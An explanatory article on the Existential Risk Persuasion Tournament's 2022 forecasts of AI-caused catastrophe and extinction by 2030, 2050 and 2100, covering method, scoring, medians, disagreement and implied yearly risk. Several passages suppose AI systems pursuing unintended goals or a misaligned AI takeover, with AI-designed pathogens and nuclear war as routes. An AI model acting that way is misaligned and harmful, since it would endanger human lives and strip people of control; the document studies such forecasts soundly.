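# Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

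## The tournament and the questions it asked about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons, pandemics or some other cause would kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Some were specialists in these dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists who had proved accurate on short-run questions in earlier forecasting tournaments.

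The worry about AI is that systems more capable than people may pursue goals nobody intended, or that people may use such systems to build weapons, and that either could cause mass death. The AI experts' median forecasts of these risks were roughly 5 to 200 times those of the superforecasters, and the gap was widest for the nearest date.

### Why the institute ran it

The idea for the tournament dates from the summer of 2021, when Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier research identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant. Karger describes its origins in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and people were widely citing its table of risks to humanity, although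 the estimates were one person's views. Then COVID-19 arrived, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of expert beliefs about such risks and could not find one.

They also found that earlier writers had meant very different things by "AI risk", from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. Karger's team spent about six months writing definitions so that forecasters who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. Karger compares the result to long-running surveys of economists' inflation expectations, which provide a reference set of numbers that people can dispute and track over time.

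In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers recall that they also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, an aim reflected in the word "persuasion" in the tournament's name. They also wanted to know whether forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions tended to share a particular view of the long run.

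### Who took part

The published headcounts conflict. Hadshar, in a post co-written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Later statements from the institute give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which fits the table.

The superforecasters had earned the name by forecasting questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, nearly all of which resolved within two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Two analysts independently sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. About 30 of the experts counted as AI experts, and every "AI expert" median in the results is the middle of their answers.

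Those 30 were volunteers. The organisers asked for at least three hours a week over three to four months and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They posted the call for participants on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the gravest threats. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the July 2023 post that launched the full report, picked out two figures from it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

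Both facts could push the expert medians up, since people already worried about AI had more reason to sign up and perhaps more reason to stay. The size of this effect is unknown. The report cautions that the volunteers do not represent the experts in their fields. The AI medians are best read as the views of one engaged and probably rather worried group.

### Four stages

Participants began alone. Each gave a first set of forecasts before seeing anyone else's.

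In the second stage, the organisers put superforecasters in teams together and experts from all the fields in separate teams, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged these into mixed teams, so a superforecaster who thought extinction from AI was close to impossible might be arguing with someone who worked on preventing it. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update.

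Teammates, who knew each other mostly by username, argued in comment threads. At every stage participants gave reasons for their forecasts, about five million words in total, and the institute awarded prizes for good explanations. Each team also summarized its members' main arguments.

Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics like the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more. Karger concedes that too few people answered the shorter-run questions early on for the institute to measure whether views on them converged. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

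### What the AI questions covered

For AI catastrophe, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. With about eight billion people alive in 2022, that means more than 800 million deaths, over ten times the toll of the Second World War. For AI extinction, it asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Participants answered each question for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

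An AI extinction by any of these dates would also count as an AI catastrophe, because to fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100, the population would have to shrink by more than half in some five-year period. A consistent forecaster therefore never gives extinction a higher probability than catastrophe. The questions did not specify how AI would cause the disaster. In their written summaries, teams considered AI-designed pathogens, nuclear war and attacks on supply chains.

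Both questions would resolve "no" if AI systems, or a small group of people in command of them, took power permanently but left everyone alive. Many writers on existential risk would count that outcome among the worst possible, and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, includes it. The organisers presumably chose deaths because a judge can count them. As a result, we can infer little from a low forecast of AI extinction about how likely the forecaster thought humans were to stay in charge, and such forecasts are at best loosely comparable with estimates like Ord's.

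The form of a question can affect estimates of very small probabilities as much as its content does. The institute separately surveyed members of the public, and their median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds instead of percentages and showed different example probabilities. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this effect because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on the participants. They also had anchors in the background material on AI risk, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

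### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check in time

Most forecasting tournaments reward people for how closely their predictions match what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an event that does not happen scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

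A prize awarded once the result is known is useless as an incentive for a question about 2100, since most participants will not live to see the result. Nobody could collect a prize after human extinction either, so a forecaster who cared only about the money should always give extinction a probability of zero.

For every date after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued for this method three months before the tournament opened.

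1. The question is whether people will live permanently on Mars by 2100. Ana and Ben each give their own forecast, and both say 30%.
2. Each then predicts the median answer of the superforecasters and the median answer of the experts. Ana expects 20% and 40%. Ben assumes that everyone sees it as he does and writes 30% for both.
3. The organisers collect all the forecasts and work out the true medians, which turn out to be 25% and 45%.
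4. Ana missed by 5 points on each. Ben missed by 5 and by 15. On a simple rule that adds up the misses, Ana's total of 10 beats Ben's 20, and Ana earns the better score.

The scores could be calculated without waiting until 2100, but they didn't use the 30% that Ana and Ben gave for Mars itself, so the incentive to make one's own forecasts accurate is indirect. The theory is that if the other forecasters are skilled and are trying hard, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right answer yourself. In game theory terms, Karger and colleagues want rules that make honest effort the only stable way to play, which means ruling out alternatives such as everyone agreeing in advance to say 50%. Their basic design assigns top forecasters at random to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median.

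The researchers call reciprocal scoring only a "silver standard". They report that reciprocal scores track ordinary accuracy closely, but the evidence comes from short-run questions. The method also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If all the participants misjudged AI in the same direction, the highest scores would go to those who best predicted that misjudgment.

Forecasts for 2030 don't have this problem, because the institute can compare them with events, but the incentive for accuracy is still weak, because a tenfold difference between small probabilities can barely change the score. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% receives a Brier penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% receives a penalty of 0.000001.

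### How to read the results

The institute reports each group's median forecast, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. A few very high answers would pull an average far above most people's forecasts. One superforecaster's opening estimate for AI extinction by 2030 was 21.9%, while the group's final median was one in a million. Among 88 people, a single answer of that size adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the average, roughly 2,500 times the median. The median is also less affected by careless entries, and participants later complained of some. However, it doesn't show the minority who were very worried. The institute takes the median separately for each question and date, so a row of medians may not match any one person's beliefs.

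Each dated forecast is a cumulative probability, meaning the chance that the event happens at any time up to the stated date. A forecast for 2050 includes everything in the forecast for 2030, so it should never be lower, though one participant recalled teammates who broke this rule. A forecaster who gives a higher number for 2100 than for 2030 does not necessarily expect the danger to grow, since the later date allows more time for something to go wrong.

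To see whether the danger grows, one needs the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Take a household boiler that has a 10% chance of breaking down in any year it is still working. Its hazard rate is 10%, year after year. The cumulative probability of a breakdown is 10% after one year, 19% after two and about 65% after ten. In general, with a constant hazard rate *h*, the cumulative probability *P* after *n* years is

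*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

and, going the other way, *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). When *P* is small, dividing it by *n* gives nearly the same answer. A real boiler wears out, so its hazard rate climbs with age, and then the cumulative probability rises faster than the formula predicts. Forecasts for several dates make it possible to check for that kind of change.

News of the results often included the claim that experts saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. That figure, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers extinction from every cause and comes from experts in all the tournament's fields, including nuclear and biological specialists. The matching figure for superforecasters is 1%. It is easy to mistake these figures for forecasts of extinction from AI. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives both correctly but later quotes them as forecasts about AI.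 The median forecast for extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

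## The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and the disagreement inside each group

Those two medians for 2100 are among twelve, one for each combination of two groups, two outcomes and three dates. The table lists all twelve as Hadshar reports them, and adds the AI experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
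| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Experts ÷ superforecasters | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Experts ÷ superforecasters | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The ratio between the experts' median forecast and the superforecasters' shrinks as the date moves further away. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the superforecasters' one in a million. The ratio is probably so large because a lot would have to happen within about eight years of the tournament. Somebody would have to build a far more capable AI, the AI would have to gain the means to kill on an enormous scale, and the killing would have to reach almost everyone on Earth. A forecaster who doubts each step multiplies several small probabilities together and gets a tiny one. By 2100, even slow progress could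 produce such an AI, so doubts about speed matter less.

In percentage points, though, the gap between the two groups grows. For extinction it goes from about 0.02 points in 2030 to 2.6 in 2100, and for catastrophe from 0.3 to almost 10. The gap in points matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The ratio better shows how differently the two groups see the world. To move from one in a million to 1 in 5,000, a forecaster would need evidence about 200 times more likely to turn up if extinction is coming than if it isn't. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the specialists as more pessimistic "especially on long-run threats" from AI, which fits the gap in points but not the ratio.

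The medians in the table also give a rough estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. Every AI extinction counts as an AI catastrophe, so the estimate is the extinction median divided by the catastrophe median. For 2030 it is 1% for superforecasters and about 6% for experts. For 2100 it is 18% and 25%. These are ratios of medians from separate questions, so no individual forecaster necessarily held the implied view. Still, they suggest that, for 2100, the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe and much less about how bad it would be.

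The superforecasters' AI forecasts look less dismissive when compared with their forecasts for other dangers. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by every date, with nuclear medians of 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. Their median for human extinction from nuclear weapons is 0.001% by 2030, ten times the AI figure, but 0.074% by 2100, about a fifth of the AI figure. Their median for extinction from natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids, is only 0.0043% by 2100.

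When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The only exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar explains that participants thought AI risk was underfunded at the margin, which is compatible with thinking the danger was small.

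### What the medians hide

The 88 superforecasters had a median forecast of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100, but they disagreed widely. In the individual answers the institute published, their highest forecast was about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero. The 29 AI experts were somewhat closer together. Two gave answers far below the rest, and the other 27 ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, with no obvious cluster.

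Quantiles are more useful than extremes, which can come from one or two unusual participants. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses the answers of superforecasters and experts from every field together, excluding answers of exactly zero. When its figures are converted to totals for the period up to 2100, the median forecast for AI extinction is about 1%. One participant in twenty gave less than about one in a million, and one in twenty gave more than 37%, which is roughly 390,000 times the lower figure. Participants disagreed much less about nuclear extinction, for which the same calculation gives a range from about 7 in a million to 4%, a factor of some 5,600.

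Because the answers are so scattered, the result depends heavily on the choice of average. The same analysis converts each answer to a yearly risk of AI extinction and averages the results in several ways. The ordinary mean is 0.12% a year, the median is 0.013%, and the geometric mean, which gives very low answers more weight because it averages orders of magnitude, is 0.0055%. Over 78 years those rates compound to roughly 9%, 1% and 0.4%. The highest is about 22 times the lowest, a bigger difference than the one between experts and superforecasters for 2100. The institute had good reasons to report medians, but the much higher mean matters to anyone who treats the pessimists' answers as information rather than noise.

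Disagreement within the groups was widest for 2030, the nearest date. The AI experts' forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, and the middle half of the superforecasters' forecasts covered a wider range for 2030 than for 2100. The 15 participants who specialised in existential risk in general agreed to within one or two orders of magnitude about 2100, but even they disagreed widely about 2030.

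The wider spread in the 2030 forecasts may be less alarming than it sounds, because it is measured on a logarithmic scale, on which each step is a factor of ten. A person who writes 0.0001% for 2030 and a person who writes 0.0000001% are three steps apart, yet both are sure that AI will not wipe out humanity this decade, and they would probably make the same decisions. A person who writes 1% for 2100 and a person who writes 50% are less than two steps apart but would want very different policies, so the disagreement about 2100 matters more.

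Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Taken literally, this means that no evidence could change their minds, because updating a forecast multiplies the odds by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. Some of them may have rounded down from a tiny probability, such as one in a billion. The zeros don't distort the median, because any other answer below the median would have had the same effect on it. But they are awkward for the reputation of the superforecasters, who are supposed to be good at using probabilities carefully.

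Despite this scatter, the superforecasters' 88 answers pin down their medians reasonably well. With only 29 AI experts, chance has a larger effect. By a standard calculation, the true median of the population these experts came from lies between the tenth and twentieth of their ranked answers about 94% of the time. If the 27 who weren't outliers were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.1% and 100%, the tenth answer would be just under 1% and the twentieth about 10%. A second group of 29 similar volunteers could therefore easily have produced a median for 2100 of 1.5% or 6%. Both are above the superforecasters' 0.38%, so chance in the draw of experts probably doesn't explain the gap, but the "8" in the table is only a rough figure. This calculation covers only chance variation among similar volunteers and cannot correct for who volunteered in the first place.

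The experts who ranked in the top fifth of their group at reciprocal scoring gave forecasts much closer to those of the superforecasters. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of each group.

| Outcome | Best fifth at predicting others | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| | AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
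| AI extinction | Superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| | AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The five AI experts who best predicted other forecasters' answers gave a lower median probability of extinction by 2100 than the superforecasters as a whole. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters also tend to be good at predicting events, this is a reason to lean towards the lower forecasts.

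The evidence for that is thin, partly because the sample is only five people. The superforecasters' overall lead in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting one another, as the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters form a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts together a lot, which would help them guess each other's answers whether or not those answers were right. The five experts may have had a similar advantage. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert who already shared the superforecasters' doubts would have found their answers easier to predict.

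### Whether people can estimate very small probabilities

One can check ordinary forecasts by counting. If someone assigns a 75% chance to each of a hundred events, about 75 of them should happen. Checking one-in-a-million forecasts this way would take millions of forecasts, and nobody has made that many. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where the answer was rarely so extreme, so their record gives little evidence of whether their "one in a million" should have been one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

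In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's post about the tournament, Morris (2023) describes two opposite errors in how people judge very unlikely events. In daily life, people mostly treat such events as impossible, but when asked to think hard about one, they tend to overestimate its probability. A tournament that spends months asking people to think about human extinction could well produce the second error. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers might be too high or too low.

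The public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when the institute changed how it asked the question. The 912 college graduates who first answered in percentages gave medians of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten reference probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

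The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so its lower figures can't be taken as what people really believed. Percentages may have pushed answers up, but the new examples may also have pulled them down. Someone who has just read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 will probably give odds that low or lower. A better experiment would vary the two separately, giving some people percentages with rare events and others odds with common ones. The survey does show that most members of the public had no stable number in mind for either kind of extinction.

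It is harder to judge whether this applies to the tournament's participants. They had months to think, and they could clearly write small percentages, since the superforecasters' median for 2030 has three zeros after the decimal point. But even a much weaker effect than the public's could make the comparison between the groups meaningless. Suppose that a switch to odds had lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the AI experts' ten-thousandfold, both far less than the public's drop. The medians for extinction by 2100 would then be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the disagreement between the groups would almost disappear. Nobody has shown that the participants' answers would change in this way.

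The wording of the extinction question may also push the forecasts up. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo notes that a fall from eight billion people to 5,000 means the death of 99.99994% of humanity. He suspects that many forecasters were imagining a loss of 99% or 99.99%. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive, 160 times the extinction threshold of 5,000. If Grilo is right, the extinction forecasts are too high in both groups, but the catastrophe forecasts don't have this problem because their threshold, the death of one person in ten, is easy to picture. For this reason, and because they involve larger probabilities, the catastrophe medians are probably more trustworthy than the extinction medians, at least for 2050 and 2100.

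Morris suggests checking whether good forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny probabilities, testing them in simulated worlds where the true chance is known, and asking them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Another reader of the post proposed asking for the order of magnitude first and then the exact figure.

### The anchoring objection

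The tournament's background material on AI risk listed four estimates of exactly 5%, along with estimates of 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Critics argue that the AI experts anchored on the 5%, meaning that they stayed close to a number they had just seen. The critics add that superforecasters departed from the listed estimates because they have more practice at resisting anchoring and may have noticed that most of the estimates came from one intellectual community. On this view, the experts' 3% forecast for extinction reflects the background material more than the risk from AI.

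Anchoring probably had some effect, but it doesn't explain the gap well. Both groups saw the same list, so experts would have to be much more suggestible than superforecasters, which is possible but untested. A strong anchor should also make answers cluster, but the experts' answers for 2100 ranged from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their median forecast for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, lower than anything on the list except the bottom of the "0 to 10%" range, so they were evidently willing to move away from 5% when they thought the date justified it.

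The anchor may even have lowered some forecasts. One participant, who gave a 22% chance of extinction from AI, suspected that teammates saw Ord's 10% as the extreme pessimist's position and did not want to go above it. If they were anchored this way, the true gap between the groups would be larger than the table shows.

AI researchers outside the tournament gave similar answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered one of the survey's questions gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That outcome is broader than extinction, so a median somewhat above the tournament's 3% is about what one would expect. A reading list for tournament participants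 can't explain the similarity. But these researchers also gave numerical probabilities, and 5% is a natural way to write "unlikely, but I take it seriously", so their agreement with the tournament's experts doesn't remove the worry about percentages.

The 2026 paper also reports answers to an adapted version of the same question from the audience of a public event at Harvard about AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The paper attributes much of the difference to the audience having chosen to come, though the question was also worded slightly differently, offered ranges instead of a blank space and was asked more than two years later. Self-selection also affected the tournament's experts, and it seems a more promising explanation for some of the gap than the list of earlier estimates.

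### Other forecasters' numbers

Other groups of forecasters have given higher odds of AI disaster than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' medians would carry more weight if good forecasters generally agreed that the odds are low. Hadshar quotes forecasts from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, of 3.99% for an AI failure that cuts the population by more than 10% by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction. Both fall between the medians of the tournament's two groups.

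Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. This is about 12 times the superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe and 66 times their median for AI extinction, but it includes takeovers in which nobody dies, while the tournament counted only deaths. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would come before AI systems able to plan and act strategically, which raises its figure slightly. It left out deaths from people misusing AI, which the tournament's questions included, and this lowers its figure relative to the tournament's.

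If half of all such takeovers killed more than a tenth of humanity, Samotsvety's 25% would imply a 12.5% chance of AI catastrophe by that route alone. That is almost exactly the AI experts' median and about six times the superforecasters'. The half is an invented figure, but Samotsvety's estimate would fall to the superforecasters' 2.13% only if fewer than one takeover in eleven were that deadly. Forecasters with good records on short-run questions evidently don't always give AI catastrophe a low probability. The superforecasters were a larger group and had prizes, while Samotsvety's members may have thought about AI for longer and understood the technology better, though that last part is a guess.

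## The yearly risk that the dated forecasts imply

The tournament's three dates are unevenly spaced. The end of 2030 is about eight years after forecasting closed, 2050 is twenty years later, and 2100 is fifty years after that. Converting the forecasts into yearly hazard rates corrects for the unequal gaps and shows when each group expected the danger to be greatest.

### From cumulative forecasts to yearly rates

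The formula for the boiler assumed one hazard rate from start to finish. To let the rate differ between periods, one can apply the same reasoning to each period separately. Call the cumulative probability at the start of a period *F*₁, the cumulative probability at its end *F*₂, and its length in years *n*. The chance of reaching the start without a disaster is 1 − *F*₁, and the chance of reaching the end without one is 1 − *F*₂. With a hazard rate of *h*, each year multiplies the chance of having escaped so far by 1 − *h*, so

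1 − *F*₂ = (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *h*)ⁿ

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. When *h* is small, −ln(1 − *h*) is almost exactly *h*, which gives

*h* ≈ [ln(1 − *F*₁) − ln(1 − *F*₂)] / *n*

If the danger varies within the period, the result is its average.

Take the AI experts' median for AI catastrophe by 2030, which was 0.35%.

1. When forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, no AI catastrophe had happened, so *F*₁ is 0 and ln(1 − *F*₁) is also 0.
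2. *F*₂ is 0.0035. The logarithm of 0.9965 is −0.003506.
3. From 31 October 2022 to 31 December 2030 is eight years and 61 days, or 8.17 years.
4. Dividing 0.003506 by 8.17 gives 0.00043, which is 0.043% a year, or about 1 in 2,300.

The forecast probability of catastrophe rises from 0.35% by 2030 to 5% by 2050, so the probability of no catastrophe falls from 0.9965 to 0.95. The natural logarithms of those two numbers differ by 0.047787. Dividing by 20 years gives a risk of 0.24% a year, or about 1 in 420.

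Nobody in the tournament forecast yearly rates. Those in the table are arithmetic on the medians that Hadshar reports.

| Outcome | Group | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| | AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| | Experts ÷ superforecasters | 35 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.000012% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
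| | AI experts | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| | Experts ÷ superforecasters | 200 | 36 | 5.5 |

For the second half of the century, the experts' yearly rates are five to six times the superforecasters' for both outcomes. The experts' cumulative forecast of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters' because it also includes the years before 2050, for which the two groups' rates are much further apart.

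### Why the rates rise after 2030

After 2030, the experts' yearly rate for catastrophe rises nearly sixfold and the superforecasters' about 30-fold. For extinction, the experts' rate rises about 22-fold and the superforecasters' about 120-fold.

One would expect the yearly risk to rise, because in 2022 nobody had built an AI system that could kill 800 million people. The risk in any later year is roughly the chance that such a system exists by then, multiplied by the yearly danger it would pose if it did. The chance that one exists can only grow, so the yearly risk should rise for a while even if the systems become no more dangerous.

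The superforecasters' lower numbers can't come only from expecting the same events a fixed number of years later than the experts did. The superforecasters must also have expected slower progress throughout the century, or less danger from advanced AI once it arrived. A fixed delay would be the same length at every level of risk. If each yearly rate stays constant within its period, the superforecasters' cumulative risk of catastrophe reaches 0.35%, the experts' figure for 2030, in about the middle of 2040, a delay of roughly ten years. But the experts' cumulative risk reaches 2.13%, the superforecasters' figure for 2100, in 2038, which makes the delay 62 years.

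### Why three of the rates ease after 2050

After 2050, both groups' rates for catastrophe fall, and so does the experts' rate for extinction. Some of these forecasters may have expected people to have learned to control AI by then, but the rates could fall even if none of them expected this.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 18% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. If it is, the risk of catastrophe stays at 1.5% a year from 2031 onwards; otherwise, AI causes no catastrophe after 2030. If AI is dangerous, the chance of a catastrophe is therefore 26% between 2031 and 2050, and 65% between 2031 and 2100. Multiplying these by 18% gives 4.7% and 11.7%. Adding 0.35% for the years up to 2030 brings her forecasts to almost exactly 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, the AI experts' medians.

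The average yearly risk implied by her forecasts falls after 2050, although she doesn't expect the danger to shrink. The hazard rate counts only futures in which no catastrophe has happened yet, and each year without one makes it a little more likely that AI was safe all along. Similarly, if a few boilers in a batch are faulty, the faulty ones break first, so the breakdown rate among the rest drops even though no boiler has improved.

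### The superforecasters' late risk of extinction

The exception is the superforecasters' yearly risk of extinction, which rises nearly fivefold after 2050. In their forecasts, 92% of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 falls in the second half of the century. A constant yearly risk would put about 64% there, because those fifty years make up 64% of the time covered. In the experts' extinction forecasts, the share is 63%.

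Dividing the extinction rate by the catastrophe rate roughly estimates how often a catastrophe would go on to kill almost everyone. The result for 2031–2050 is 4% for superforecasters and 23% for experts, and for 2051–2100 it is 25% for both. The superforecasters apparently agreed with the experts about how deadly an AI catastrophe would be, but only for the later period. Perhaps they thought that an AI system of the 2040s could start a war or release a pathogen, but that hunting down the last isolated communities would take a much more capable one.

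That reading depends on the median for 2050 being fairly exact, and it may not be. If the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 had been 0.11% instead of 0.03%, the yearly rate would have been the same before and after 2050. Individual answers to this question differed by many factors of ten, so a fourfold error in the median would not be surprising.

### Comparison with nuclear weapons and natural disasters

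The superforecasters answered the same questions about other dangers, so the same formula works for those. These rates are also calculated from their medians in Hadshar's post. "Natural causes" excludes disease, as in the tournament's question.

| Cause | Outcome | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Catastrophe | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| | Extinction | 0.00012% | 0.00045% | 0.0013% |
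| Natural causes | Catastrophe | 0.00032% | 0.00062% | 0.00070% |
| | Extinction | 0.000049% | 0.000050% | 0.000058% |
| Any cause | Catastrophe | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| | Extinction | 0.0012% | 0.015% | 0.014% |

The superforecasters' yearly rate for nuclear catastrophe is nearly flat. Countries already have nuclear weapons and could use them in any year, so the danger doesn't depend on an invention. The superforecasters' nuclear rate is 50 times their AI rate up to 2030, less than twice as high from 2031 to 2050, and 1.6 times as high after 2050. The AI experts' rate for AI catastrophe before 2030, 0.043% a year, is also lower than the superforecasters' nuclear rate, but from 2031 to 2050 it is more than three times as high.

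A flat rate is also easier to defend when there is a history to base it on. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) points out that the world has almost 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, but that participants were still unsure how to turn it into a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in the past. This is hard because a nuclear catastrophe has never happened. If the risk were 0.061% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be about 95%. At 0.5% a year, it would still be 67%. Eighty years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only very high rates. Forecasters had even less history to use for AI.

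The same post gives 8% as the domain experts' median for nuclear catastrophe by 2100, twice the superforecasters' 4%. For AI, the experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters'. Expertise, or whatever leads people to become experts, was associated with higher forecasts in both fields, but the difference was much larger for AI, which has no track record.

Forecasts of natural disasters provide a useful check on the method. A large asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth in 2040 than in 2025, so sensible forecasts should give a constant rate. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from natural causes give a rate that is constant to within about 20%, although the probabilities are tiny. Their catastrophe medians for the same causes give a rate that roughly doubles, so a change of about twofold can apparently appear when forecasters have no reason to expect one. The rise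 in the superforecasters' AI rates after 2030 is far too large to dismiss in this way, but the later fall in three of the AI rates, by between 21% and 36%, is well within that margin.

The superforecasters' nuclear extinction rate also keeps rising, which makes the late rise in their AI extinction rate harder to interpret. The nuclear extinction rate grows about tenfold between the first period and the last, while the nuclear catastrophe rate barely changes. Superforecasters may have expected deadlier weapons later in the century. Or many of them may have given the smallest number that felt reasonable when asked about human extinction within eight years, whatever the cause. In that case, the very low rates before 2030 would partly reflect how they answered such questions, and the steep rise afterwards would be exaggerated for AI as well.

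### Estimates with different end dates

Yearly rates also make it easier to compare the tournament with earlier estimates, which often end at other dates. Hadshar lists Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 and the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% chance by 2070. Ord's estimate covers about a century and Carlsmith's about fifty years, so both work out at roughly 0.1% a year.

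Averaged over 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' 3% forecast for extinction implies a risk of 0.039% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies 0.0049%. The AI experts' yearly rate is within a factor of three of Ord's and Carlsmith's, while the superforecasters' is about 20 times lower than either. Ord and Carlsmith also counted catastrophes that people could survive, so their rates ought to be higher than rates for extinction alone.

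### What three medians cannot reveal

These yearly rates are averages over 20 or 50 years, so they can't show which year, or even which decade, is the most dangerous. The experts' 0.24% a year for 2031–2050 could mean a steady risk, or it could mean a risk of about 1% a year from 2036 to 2040, when some dangerous system first comes into use, and none in the other fifteen years. The average falls after 2050, but the risk could still rise at first. If all the experts' remaining risk came in the 2050s, that decade would have a rate of 0.77% a year, about three times the average for the twenty years before it.

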